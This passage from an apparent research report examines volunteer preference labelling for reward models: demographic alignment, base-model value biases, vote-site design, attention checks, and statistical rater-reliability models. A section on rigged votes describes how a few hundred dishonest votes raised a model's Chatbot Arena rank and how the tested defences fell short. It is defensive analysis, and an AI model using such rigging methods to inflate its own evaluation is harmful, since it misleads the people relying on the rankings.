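Elle then measured how far these percentages were from the percentage of a group's members who chose each answer. An alignment of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the greatest possible mismatch.

Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. On questions built from PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for one of the OpenAssistant models. But different reward models tended to match the same groups best. When Elle ranked the Pew groups by alignment, the rankings from different reward models had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher for groups defined by income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and low for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South and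 people with less formal education. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt barely helped, and most models matched the groups better without it.

Alignment partly measures how strongly a reward model favours one answer over another. Suppose the public splits 60/40 between two answers. A reward model that favours the majority's answer by 3 points gives it a probability of 95 per cent, and its alignment is 0.65. A reward model that favours the minority's answer by 0.1 points gives the majority's answer a probability of 47.5 per cent, and its alignment is 0.875. The second model ranks the answers in the wrong order but has higher alignment because it scores them almost equally. The gap between 0.930 and 0.732 may therefore reflect the size of the models' scores as much as which answers they favour.

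The shared ranking of groups could have a similar cause. Any indecisive model will be closer to a group whose members are divided than to one whose members agree, and groups with more extreme political views ranked poorly. Ranking the groups against an imaginary model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the pattern this explains. The raters' backgrounds seem unlikely to explain it, since OpenAssistant recruited from an online machine-learning community, which probably had few less-educated Southerners.

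### Values from the base model

A reward model is built on a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of this earlier learning remains after reward training. (Elle and Kirk are among the co-authors, so these studies aren't fully independent.) They had ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had already trained reward models on both bases with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

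The same contrast appeared across all ten reward models. Those based on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and those based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". Christian and colleagues also found the difference in the underlying language models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical settings and data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Runs with more data ended with smaller gaps, and removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. The choice between two datasets had little effect.

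By that standard, a small volunteer project would leave much of the base model's influence in place, while compar:IA's 250,000 votes would be enough if a developer could lawfully use them all. But the threshold doesn't hold for every model. In an exploratory test with a third base, Qwen, the gap remained after 100,000 pairs. It also remained in reward models another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs, using a method designed to preserve more of the original language model. One-word answers are also a narrow test, though earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

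Preference training can also leave a model's values nearly unchanged. In *Value Drifts* (2025), models first learned to imitate example answers, then went through preference training on two popular public datasets. With all three training methods tested, the models largely kept the stances they had learned from the example answers on subjects such as abortion.

This seems to conflict with the differences that Ali and colleagues found, but the choice of responses may explain both findings. A model can learn a rater's values from a label only if the responses being compared differ in values. Ali and colleagues deliberately generated responses from opposing points of view, whereas two ordinary answers about basil or spreadsheets may differ only in length and tone. If this explanation is right, volunteers' backgrounds will mostly affect the model's style on everyday prompts, and its values mainly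 on contested ones. An experiment could test this by giving the same raters both kinds of pair.

### Frequency and motives

The paid studies provide almost no evidence about how often people choose to take part, because their organisers set the level of participation. PRISM asked everyone for six conversations, Ali and colleagues asked for five ratings, and Petrova and colleagues set quotas for each group. Arena's logs show how often people vote but not their backgrounds. Without a dataset that contains both, a developer can't calculate how much of a reward model's bias comes from one group voting more than another.

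The effect of volunteers' motives on a reward model's values is also untested. None of these studies asked raters why they took part and then compared their labels by motive. Paid participants are all motivated at least partly by money, and they probably include few people who would test chatbots for fun. Someone who volunteers to help science may judge answers differently from someone who wants to expose a model's mistakes, or any difference may disappear after controlling for age and familiarity with AI.

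A voting site could test whether visitors' motives change what a reward model learns by asking new visitors why they came and showing everyone the same fixed set of pairs. Researchers would train one reward model on each motive group's labels, and further models on random halves of all the labels. A difference between the motive groups' models would count as an effect of motive only if it were larger than the difference between the random-half models. Repeating the test on a second base model would show whether the effect is large compared with that of the base model. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in how often two groups choose the same kind of answer would require about 1,600 independent choices from each group, more than twice the number of ratings that Ali and colleagues had from Black participants.

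## Collecting labels and removing invalid ones

A site that doesn't record the right information from the start can't measure some of its biases later. compar:IA, for instance, can neither cap its busiest visitors nor reweight visitors by age. A project therefore has to make most of its decisions about bias before the first vote. Once votes arrive, it has to remove those from bots and from people who weren't reading, without removing those from careful readers with unusual tastes.

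### Recording who votes

Each volunteer needs a lasting pseudonymous identifier, a code that links her votes to one another but not to her name. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) recommends that ecological projects keep such identifiers to model differences between volunteers. On a voting site, the identifier also lets the developer limit one person's influence and delete every vote from a bot. A login is the most reliable way to create an identifier. A browser cookie deters fewer visitors, but gives the same person a new identifier on each device.

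Limiting how fast an account can vote makes manipulation harder. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests basing the limit on ordinary users' behaviour, for example their median number of actions. A limit at the median would restrict up to half of the honest users, so a volunteer project would do better with a higher one.

A separate cap on how many of each person's labels enter training limits the influence of enthusiasts while still letting them vote as often as they like. In the earlier example, if the developer used a random 20 labels from each of the ten enthusiasts and nobody else exceeded the cap, the long answer's share would fall from 54.9 to 46.1 per cent, close to its share when everyone counts equally.

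Questions about age, sex, education, region and first language should be optional, since compulsory ones would probably drive people away. The answer categories should match those in official statistics, because reweighting requires each group's share of the target population. People who skip the questions may vote differently from those who answer, so the site should record refusals and compare the two groups' votes. Kosmala and colleagues advise projects that collect such details to seek approval from an ethics board.

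### What the voter sees

The site should randomize which answer appears on the left for each vote and store the order. If one model always appeared on the left, a habit of clicking left would look like a preference for that model. With random order, the same habit only adds noise.

On SciArena, a site where researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature, the first answer received 9,107 votes and the second received 9,392, or 50.8 per cent (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SciArena*). If the site assigns sides at random, any overall preference for one side was slight, though opposite habits among voters could have cancelled each other out.

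SciArena also removes bold text, bullet points and similar formatting before anyone votes. The advantage of longer answers on SciArena was a little over half of what other researchers had measured on Arena, but the voters and questions also differ, so removing the formatting may not be the cause. A developer who wants to learn which layout people like would need to keep the formatting.

Voters need a way to avoid guessing. "Equally good", "both bad" and "I can't tell" should be separate buttons, because only the first two are judgments of the answers. A person who has to choose between two answers about tax law that she can't assess may pick the more confident one. OpenAssistant told contributors in its guidelines to skip a classification if they couldn't determine whether a reply was valid, and let them mark every answer as factually incorrect on its ranking page. Even specialists need this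 option. Three of SciArena's creators reviewed 150 votes from the public and couldn't judge 17 of them because they didn't know the subject.

A small pilot can reveal faults in the design. Kosmala and colleagues describe a stream-monitoring programme in Virginia that at first recorded only which organisms were present. Analysis showed that this method consistently overrated the condition of the streams. More records of the same kind would not have corrected the error, so the programme switched to counting the organisms.

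### Pairs that the project adds

Because volunteers bring their own prompts, their votes could differ because of their tastes or their prompts. To separate these causes, the project can occasionally ask a volunteer to judge a pair from a shared pool. If 1,000 volunteers each judge one pair from a pool of 20, every pair gets about 50 votes.

Mountain Watch, a project in which hikers record the flowering of alpine plants, has a similar arrangement. Kosmala and colleagues explain that the hikers collect data at places they choose and also at fixed plots, where trained staff make observations too. The fixed plots let the organisers compare observers, while letting hikers choose other sites widens the coverage.

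The shared pool can contain several kinds of pair:

- **Gold items** have a known answer and measure whether someone is reading. The question must be factual, such as a sum that one response gets wrong, and no reasonable taste should favour the wrong response. A person who clicks at random passes one gold item half the time but gets five out of five only once in 32 attempts.
- **Repeated items** show the same person the same pair again, after an interval and with the sides swapped. They measure how consistent she is with herself.
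- **Anchor pairs** stay unchanged for the life of the project, so that a change in the votes on them reveals a shift in voters' standards.

Citizen science has used gold items for years. Stardust@home, whose volunteers search images for dust particles, mixes in images with known contents and tells volunteers their success rate. But organisers have to plan who sees the gold items. When researchers added expert labels to old Galaxy Zoo data, they found that half of the volunteers had classified only one or two of the expert-labelled images, which is too few to judge a volunteer by.

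SciArena's repeated items show why each annotator's consistency should be measured separately from agreement between annotators. In its first phase, 102 recruited researchers voted after an hour's training. When they judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94 per cent of the time. A second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82 per cent of the time. If all the disagreements had been careless mistakes, two researchers would have agreed about as often as one researcher agreed with herself. Some of the 12-point gap could come from people remembering their first vote, but much of it probably reflects lasting differences in judgment.

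### How many votes each pair needs

For factual questions, several votes are much more accurate than one. Kosmala and colleagues found that in Snapshot Serengeti, where volunteers identify animals in photographs, a single classification was right 88.6 per cent of the time and the most common answer was right 97.9 per cent of the time. But easy photographs need few votes, so collecting the same number for every photograph wastes volunteers' time.

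The second round of Galaxy Zoo had no stopping rule and collected a median of 44 votes per image. In *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks* (2018), Beck, Scarlata and colleagues reprocessed the votes on its first question, whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disc. Each image started with a 50 per cent probability of having features. Each vote raised or lowered that probability, and votes from volunteers who had done well on gold items moved it more. They stopped counting an image's votes when the probability rose above 99 per cent or fell below 0.4 per cent.

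The median fell to 9 votes per image, and the results matched the original project's labels 95.7 per cent of the time. Part of the reduction came from weighting volunteers by skill, since the median was 30 in a simulation where everyone counted equally. Collecting ten votes for every image would have taken about the same total effort, but fewer than 90 per cent of the labels would have matched. The rule did better because it stopped early on clear images and collected more votes on doubtful ones. Beck and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of votes, because two highly rated volunteers could settle an image on their own and were occasionally wrong.

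This kind of rule doesn't suit preferences. Suppose volunteers prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, and a site stops collecting votes once one answer leads by four. Voting lasts 13 votes on average and always ends with a clear winner, which is A about 84 per cent of the time and B about 16 per cent. While a 60/40 split on a galaxy means doubt about a fact, the same split between two answers may accurately reflect opinion, and the developer needs to record it to get the right reward gap.

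To measure preferences, a project should therefore fix the number of votes in advance, or stop once its estimate of the share of volunteers preferring each answer is precise enough, regardless of which answer is ahead. With nine votes, the margin of error is about 32 percentage points either way, and with fifty it is about 14. Rules that stop collecting votes once an answer is nearly certain are still useful for checking gold items and other factual questions.

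### OpenAssistant's checks

OpenAssistant shows how such choices fit together in a volunteer project. Kilcher and colleagues changed the settings during collection, and the published version worked as follows:

1. Three volunteers review each new prompt for spam, breaches of the guidelines and quality. The prompt needs an acceptance score of 0.6 to continue.
2. Other volunteers write replies, usually no more than two to each message. Three volunteers review each reply, and the threshold is again 0.6.
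3. Volunteers rank the competing replies from best to worst until each reply has appeared in three rankings.
4. The site automatically deletes a reply with more than four red flags, and halts a conversation if more than 25 people decline to answer a message in it.
5. Moderators review reported messages and can delete one message or everything a user has written. A private "Trollboard" lists users with many negative labels, reports and down-votes, so that moderators know where to look first.

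Kilcher and colleagues don't define the 0.6 threshold. If it is the share of reviewers who must approve a message, two votes out of three are enough.

The checks removed worse messages on average. An automatic detector gave the 3,422 deleted messages a mean score of 1.39 per cent for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.18 per cent for the 71,359 that remained. These scores don't show how many acceptable messages the checks removed, and some were deleted only because they were replies to a deleted message.

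For a reward model, the main weakness is that nearly all of these checks apply to the messages rather than the rankings. Few of them would have caught someone who wrote good replies but ranked at random. Three rankings are also too few to measure how divided people are. If volunteers prefer A to B by 60 to 40, the majority of three will pick B about 35 per cent of the time.

The guidelines also affect what the labels mean. Rankers were supposed to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, penalise missing warnings and ignore their personal beliefs. If they did, their rankings show which replies they thought best met the guidelines, which may not be the replies they would like to receive. A developer has to decide which of these judgments to ask for, and can't call a vote invalid for breaking a rule the voter never saw.

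### The answers on offer limit what people can express

A preference vote can only record a choice between the answers shown, even if it is run perfectly. Suppose someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, and both answers stress the parent's independence. A volunteer who thinks family duty matters more cannot express this view by choosing either one. She picks the answer with the kinder tone, so her label trains the reward model to favor that tone.

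*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that this problem is widespread. It compared the preferences of 15,000 people, surveyed in representative samples from five countries, with the responses of 21 leading language models. The people varied much more than the models did, so standard ways of collecting preference data missed differences between people on two of the main dimensions along which values vary worldwide. Pairing two different models, as voting sites do, may not help much if the models tend to give similar answers.

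Zhang and colleagues addressed this by generating the candidate answers together and making them differ on purpose, so that if one stresses independence, another is more likely to stress duty. A simple instruction to the model produced this variety, and training methods then learned people's differing preferences much better. The team used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons.

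The participants were recruited, not self-selected volunteers, but the limit comes from the answers, so it should apply to any rater. It also supports the explanation suggested earlier for why raters' backgrounds seem to matter in some experiments and not in others. A volunteer project could add deliberately varied answers to its shared pool and leave ordinary prompts alone, since a question about basil doesn't need answers that reflect opposing philosophies.

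### Conduct and agreement

A project can test volunteers' conduct (whether they read the answers and voted honestly) or their agreement with other people. Tests of conduct look for bots, duplicate votes, failed gold items and people who always choose the same side. A project should exclude volunteers only on the basis of these tests, because a person can read two answers carefully and still disagree with almost everybody.

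Random order makes the test for one-sided voting fair to people of any taste. An honest voter will choose the same side ten times in a row about once in 512 attempts, so about 195 of 100,000 honest voters with ten votes each would fail by chance. Twenty in a row is a much safer threshold because it happens by chance only about once in 524,000 attempts. Duplicate tests need similar care, because a crude one would treat a class of thirty pupils as one person voting thirty times if they shared a network address and typed the same question from the blackboard.

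The next example compares an agreement test with a factual one. Of 1,000 volunteers, 50 click at random. Another 750 have common tastes and choose the majority's answer 75 per cent of the time. The remaining 200 have less common tastes and choose it 55 per cent of the time. The agreement test uses 20 shared pairs and excludes anyone who matches the majority on ten or fewer. The factual test uses ten gold items, which attentive people get right 95 per cent of the time, and excludes anyone who gets fewer than seven right.

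| Group | Volunteers | Excluded by agreement test | Excluded by factual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clickers | 50 | 29 | 41 |
| Common tastes | 750 | 10 | 1 |
| Less common tastes | 200 | 82 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 121 | 42 |

About three-quarters of the people the agreement test excludes are honest, and it removes two in five people with less common tastes. In a contested pair where 75 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller group choose A, A's true share among all honest volunteers is 63.4 per cent. The unfiltered labels give 62.8 per cent. The agreement test makes the labels less accurate, raising the figure to 67.0 per cent, while the factual test gives 63.3 per cent.

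The result depends on how common careless voting is. If half of the volunteers clicked at random, the unfiltered share would be 56.7 per cent, and the agreement test would improve it to 62.0. The factual test would do about as well, at 61.5, and would keep nearly everyone with less common tastes.

In ecology, an expert can look at a volunteer's photograph of a beetle and correct the species, but no expert can correct a volunteer's report of which answer she preferred. Baker, Drury and colleagues, in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, reviewed 259 recording schemes in 2021 and found out how 142 of them checked their records. Experts checked them in 118 schemes, while 24 used community consensus and 14 used software, with some schemes combining methods.

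Baker and colleagues' recommendation is more useful here. They propose that software or community consensus handle most records and that experts examine only flagged ones. Project FeederWatch, which counts birds at feeders, already does something similar. Its software flags unlikely species and unusually large flocks. Because rare birds do sometimes visit, a regional expert then asks the observer for a photograph or more details. Over three years, only 1.3 per cent of records needed this review. A voting site could likewise give a surprising voter a few extra gold items before deciding anything.

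SciArena goes further and excludes the votes of people who fail a test adopted from Arena. The test compares each vote with earlier votes on the same match-up, gives it a low score if few earlier voters made that choice, and combines the scores over time. Under the published formula, at a 5 per cent significance level, someone who kept choosing what only a fifth of earlier voters chose could fail after about 20 votes. The test would exclude some bots, but it could also exclude a careful reader who dislikes the style most voters prefer.

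Zhao and colleagues' hand review is a better way to measure quality. Of the 133 public votes that the reviewers could judge, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. Each vote had only one reviewer, so "wrong" is one specialist's opinion, and the true error rate could plausibly be from 5 to 15 per cent. But this method estimates the error rate without excluding anyone, and any project has time to check 150 votes.

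### Rigged votes

The best argument for agreement tests is that some people cheat. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how easily a dishonest voter could change Arena's public ranking. Using a copy of about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, they found that a few hundred rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank.

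They also tested several defences. One suspended any user who had cast the same vote 100 times in a row, which removed about 80 per cent of the gain from one of the simplest kinds of rigging. Few honest voters would ever cast such a run of votes. Another defence flagged users whose votes departed from the normal pattern. It caught some kinds of rigging, but detection fell to 20 per cent when about a fifth of the rigged votes imitated ordinary ones.

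The third defence discarded individual votes that contradicted the models' past results. At its strictest setting, it ignored any vote for a model with less than a 30 per cent chance of winning. Rigging still raised the target model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest setting. The strictest setting would also discard many honest votes. If people prefer A's answers to B's by 75 to 25, it would delete every vote for B, and the remaining votes would all favour A.

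Min and colleagues conclude that none of these defences fully prevents rigging. But logins, voting limits for each account and checks for repeated votes make rigging harder without penalising volunteers for their tastes. Neither Min and colleagues nor *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested the effect of rigging on a reward model. A few hundred false labels would probably change little in a dataset of a million, but they could make up most of the labels on a subject that few other volunteers ask about.

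### Judging users without gold items

Commercial chat products sometimes show a user two answers to her own question and ask which is better. The company can't easily slip in gold items there, because she came with work to do. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate her attention from her ordinary choices. The company generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then counts how often she picks the stronger model's answer. The chance that she does so is

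$$P(\text{picks the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the share of attentive people who prefer the stronger model's answer, and $\eta$ is her attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74 per cent of the time and a random clicker 50 per cent. Over 50 votes, that means about 37 choices against 25, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Over four votes it means three against two, which is not, and the average on Arena is below four votes per identifier.

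Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. Attentive choices came from an existing reward model and careless ones from coin tosses. In one set of tests, a fifth of the users were mostly careless, and the method kept the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive. A model trained on their labels beat the original model 67 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without the filter. On a second set of prompts, the filter raised the win rate from 67 to 73 per cent. The filter made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then chose alike.

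The simulation leaves out differences in taste, the difficulty that matters most for volunteers. One reward model stood in for every attentive user, so they all had the same taste and any departure from it was carelessness. Real people may prefer the weaker model's answers for good reasons, such as shorter replies or plainer English. Someone who reads everything and prefers the weaker model half the time gets an attentiveness score of zero, the same as someone who chooses at random.

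Cai and Li acknowledge a version of this problem. A fully attentive user from a group that prefers the stronger model 60 per cent of the time produces the same votes as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 from a group that always prefers it. The method can't distinguish these users by their votes alone, so it needs outside information about what attentive users want. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when tastes or topics differ. Until someone tests this on real users with differing tastes, a low score justifies showing a person some gold items but doesn't justify deleting her labels.

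### Keeping a record of exclusions

Tests of conduct can also be unfair. Suppose the gold items are in difficult English, and attentive volunteers who learned English as a second language get 80 per cent of the items right, while other attentive volunteers get 95 per cent. Under the rule above, about 12 per cent of the second-language speakers would fail, compared with 0.1 per cent of the others. Because the overall exclusion rate would be small, the developer might never notice that most of the attentive people it removed belonged to one group.

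A project should therefore publish the exclusion rate for each test, broken down by age, sex, first language and any other details volunteers gave. Where it has no such details, it can compare languages, devices, and new and returning visitors. If the rates differ widely between groups, someone should reread the gold items and check a sample of the excluded votes. The difference doesn't prove that the test is unfair, since carelessness may also vary between groups.

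A project can measure how much its filter changed the reward model only if it keeps the labels it removes. OpenAssistant marked messages as deleted instead of erasing them, and released a separate file of messages that it had filtered out as spam. A voting site can do the same by keeping each excluded label and recording why it was excluded. Researchers can then train one reward model with the excluded labels and one without them, and compare the two.

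## Estimating how reliable each volunteer is

Even after a project removes bots and people who weren't reading, the remaining volunteers differ in how often they answer factual questions correctly. A latent rater model estimates the unknown answers and each rater's reliability together, so the project can give more weight to people who are usually right. The method works well for volunteers who classify astronomical images. For comparisons, it helps most when many raters are careless or hostile. It can do worse than equal weighting when each person gives only a few labels, as most visitors to voting sites do. Because the model assumes that each question has a correct answer, it suits factual pairs much better than matters of taste.

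### Why one vote can outweigh two

The simplest way to combine votes is to count them. Suppose three volunteers check which of two answers, A or B, converts a recipe's measurements correctly. The first is right 90 per cent of the time on such questions, and the other two are each right 60 per cent of the time. The first votes for A and the others vote for B, so B wins by two votes to one.

If A is correct, the probability of getting these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. When both answers were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

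$$P(A \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.80$$

The majority is therefore probably wrong. The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote, where a volunteer with accuracy $p$ has weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first volunteer's weight is 2.20 and each of the others' is 0.41, so it would take six people with 60 per cent accuracy to outvote her. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, while someone who is right 10 per cent of the time has a weight of −2.20, and their votes, once reversed, are as useful as the first volunteer's.

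The result depends on the starting odds. If A had only a 20 per cent chance of being correct before anyone voted, the three votes would raise it to 50 per cent. The multiplication is valid only if the volunteers make mistakes independently. Two people who learned the same wrong conversion from the same website supply little more evidence than one, but the formula counts them as two.

A volunteer's accuracy is hard to measure. A project can test her on gold items, which have known answers, or infer her accuracy from how her votes compare with everyone else's.

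### Space Warps and its known images

The astronomy project Space Warps checks its volunteers against images with known answers. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's first search for gravitational lenses, in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 images over eight months. The software mixed in training images, which were either simulated lenses or real images in which experts had found no lens. These made up 40 per cent of the images a volunteer saw at first, falling to 10 per cent after 60 images. Volunteers learned immediately whether they had classified each training image correctly.

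From her results on the training images, the software builds a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each response for each true answer. An experienced volunteer's matrix might look like this:

| | Image has a lens | Image has no lens |
|---|---|---|
| She marks a lens | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| She marks nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The matrix records accuracy separately for images with and without a lens, because some people mark too many lenses and others hardly ever mark one. When this volunteer marks a lens in a new image, the odds that it contains one rise by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8. When she marks nothing, the odds fall to 0.2/0.9, or 22 per cent, of what they were.

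Each image started with a probability of about one in 5,000 of containing a lens, because lenses are rare. Six marks in a row from volunteers like this one would raise it to 98 per cent, above the 95 per cent at which an image became a candidate. Six blanks in a row would lower it to less than one in ten million, and the site would then retire the image. In practice, an image typically needed about ten classifications to reach either threshold. A newcomer's matrix began with 0.5 in every cell, so her votes changed nothing until she had classified some training images. The software also smoothed her early results so that a lucky start didn't give her much influence.

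Marshall and colleagues also tested giving every volunteer the same fixed accuracy of 75 per cent, which amounts to an unweighted vote. With individual matrices, the project found about 90 per cent of the simulated lenses and raised very few false alarms. With equal weights, it always found less than 80 per cent in the first stage and less than 60 per cent in the second, which used harder images. The second-stage test contained only 152 simulated lenses, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Marshall and colleagues caution that they chose simulated lenses that were fairly easy to see, so volunteers would find a smaller share of real ones.

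The weighting concentrated influence in a few volunteers. In the first stage, 375 people, or 1 per cent of the volunteers, supplied 90 per cent of the information, as measured by how much a typical vote of theirs would change the estimate for an uncertain image. This was mainly because they classified more images, since many less active volunteers were skilled too. Such concentration carries some risk even when the answers are factual. One image without a lens had received 20 indecisive classifications when a single highly rated volunteer wrongly marked it as containing one, which made it a candidate.

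### From two answers to four grades

The Euclid study of November 2026, which had 769 volunteers, extended the method to four grades, from definite lens to non-lens. Holloway and colleagues therefore needed a four-by-four matrix for each volunteer, containing the probability that she gives each grade to an image of each true grade.

Each row must add up to one, which leaves 12 numbers to estimate per person instead of two. But the median volunteer supplied only 13 classifications for this purpose, or about three per true grade. The researchers therefore started from a flat prior, which is equivalent to assuming that each volunteer had already given each grade once. If a volunteer then correctly recognises two out of three definite lenses, her estimated accuracy on them is (2 + 1)/(3 + 4), or 43 per cent, rather than 2/3. The estimate moves closer to her actual record as she classifies more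 images.

Holloway and colleagues also tried a single matrix for the whole crowd, estimated from 2,000 classifications. It worked well for non-lenses, reaching 85 per cent certainty after four votes. Individual matrices needed far fewer votes to reach the right grade for definite lenses, probably because volunteers differ in how willingly they use the top grade. A project with little information about each volunteer can therefore start with one matrix for everybody and lose little on easy cases.

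The study's figure of 1.9 volunteers to one researcher on non-lenses is based on how well each group agreed with the researchers' consensus, not on how often it was right about the sky. The team had to treat that consensus as the truth because astronomers hadn't yet confirmed enough of the lenses by other means. It scored the researchers' grades from 0 to 3 and counted an average of 2 or more as a definite lens. A volunteer who spotted a real lens that most researchers had dismissed would have been rated less reliable for it. When scoring each researcher, the team removed that person's own grades from the consensus. This is fairer, but researchers who trained in the same field probably also share some mistakes, so the figure of 1.9 may overstate their reliability.

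A planned survey will give astronomers independent distance measurements for about 10,000 lenses to calibrate against, but most preference labels have no equivalent measurement.

### Dawid–Skene: estimating answers and accuracy together

A project without known answers can still estimate reliability if several people label the same items. The standard method, from a 1979 paper by the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, starts with a guess about the right answers. It uses that guess to estimate each rater's accuracy, then uses the accuracy estimates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

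Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write out the steps for preference labels with three possible values, A better, B better or a tie. Let $\gamma_{it}$ be the probability that the true answer for pair $i$ is $t$. Let $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ be the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the true answer is $t$, and $\pi_t$ the overall share of pairs whose true answer is $t$. The first calculation finds the answers from the raters' matrices:

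$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave to pair $i$, and the product covers everyone who labelled the pair. This is the recipe calculation again, with a full matrix in place of a single accuracy. The second calculation finds the matrices from the answers:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}\,[\,y_{ij}=k\,]}{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}}$$

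The bracket equals one when the rater gave label $k$ and zero otherwise, and the sums cover the pairs she labelled. The result is the share of pairs with true answer $t$ to which she gave label $k$, with each pair weighted by the probability that its true answer is $t$. In each round, the software also updates $\pi_t$ to the average of the $\gamma_{it}$.

In this small example of how the estimates change, Ada, Ben and Cleo each judge the same ten factual pairs. All three agree on six, Cleo disagrees with the other two on three, and Ben is the only one to disagree on the last. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume even starting odds and a single accuracy for each person. The first estimate of the probability that an answer is correct is its share of the votes, so the majority's answer starts at 1 on the six unanimous pairs and 2/3 on the other four.

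| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Final | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In the first round, the three look similarly reliable. In the second, Ada's and Ben's votes count for more, so the pairs where Cleo disagreed with them look more like her mistakes. That lowers her estimated reliability and raises theirs.

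By the end, the method treats Ada as infallible after only ten labels, just because nobody ever outvoted her. Her label would then override those of any number of less reliable volunteers. The fit to the labels never gets worse from one round to the next, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best available, and even a good fit to ten labels is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

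Marshall and colleagues tried this kind of joint estimation on the Space Warps votes, fitting about 74,000 matrix entries and 430,000 image probabilities at once. It performed much like the running calculation in the first stage, and may have found slightly more lenses at the same false-alarm rate in the second. The result is encouraging, but the volunteers had practised on training images with feedback, which most voters on AI answers never receive.

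The method also needs more than one volunteer to judge the same pair of responses, because it estimates reliability from agreement between volunteers. If every volunteer brings her own prompt and nobody else judges the two responses, each pair has only one label. A voting site can therefore use Dawid–Skene only on the pairs in its shared pool.

### When some questions are harder than others

Neither method so far accounts for how difficult each item is. The Space Warps software treated a volunteer's chance of recognising a lens as the same however faint the lens was, although volunteers found lensed quasars more easily than lensed galaxies. A volunteer who happens to receive mostly hard images will therefore look less skilled than she is.

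A model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009 adds a number for each item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j b_i}}$$

where $a_j$ is the rater's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the item is. With an ability of 2, a volunteer gets an easy item ($b = 1.5$) right 95 per cent of the time and a hard one ($b = 0.2$) 60 per cent of the time. With an ability of 1, the figures are 82 and 55 per cent. Easy items therefore distinguish these two people better than hard ones, on which both are close to guessing. The extra numbers need extra data, because the software has to estimate an item's difficulty from the few people who judged it.

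Huang and colleagues argue that their version of Dawid–Skene doesn't need a separate term, because estimating the answers and reliability together already prevents unfairness to people who label ambiguous pairs. The equations don't seem to support this. When the inferred answer to a two-way question is 50/50, anyone who labelled the pair is counted as half right, whichever side she chose. A volunteer who saw mostly such pairs would get an estimated accuracy near 50 per cent even if she was excellent. A site can reduce the problem by drawing each volunteer's pairs at random from the shared pool, so that over time everyone receives a similar mix.

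### Models for comparisons

Dawid–Skene treats every pair as a separate question, but the results of comparing A with B, B with C and A with C are connected. The Bradley–Terry model uses this connection by giving each item a score. Researchers have added rater reliability to the model in two main ways.

Crowd-BT, which a group including Xi Chen and Paul Bennett introduced in 2013, mixes the ordinary prediction with its reverse:

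$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \beta\,\sigma(r_i-r_j) + (1-\beta)\,\sigma(r_j-r_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is the rater's reliability. A value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0.5 gives random choices, and 0 gives a rater who reverses every judgment. In the second kind of model, the rater's competence multiplies the score gap:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

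Here 1 again means an ordinary rater, but 0 means one who answers at random and −1 means one who reverses her judgments. The table compares a fully reliable rater with an unreliable one under each model, using a $\beta$ of 0.8 for Crowd-BT and 0.5 for the competence model.

| Score gap | Fully reliable | Crowd-BT | Competence times gap |
|---|---|---|---|
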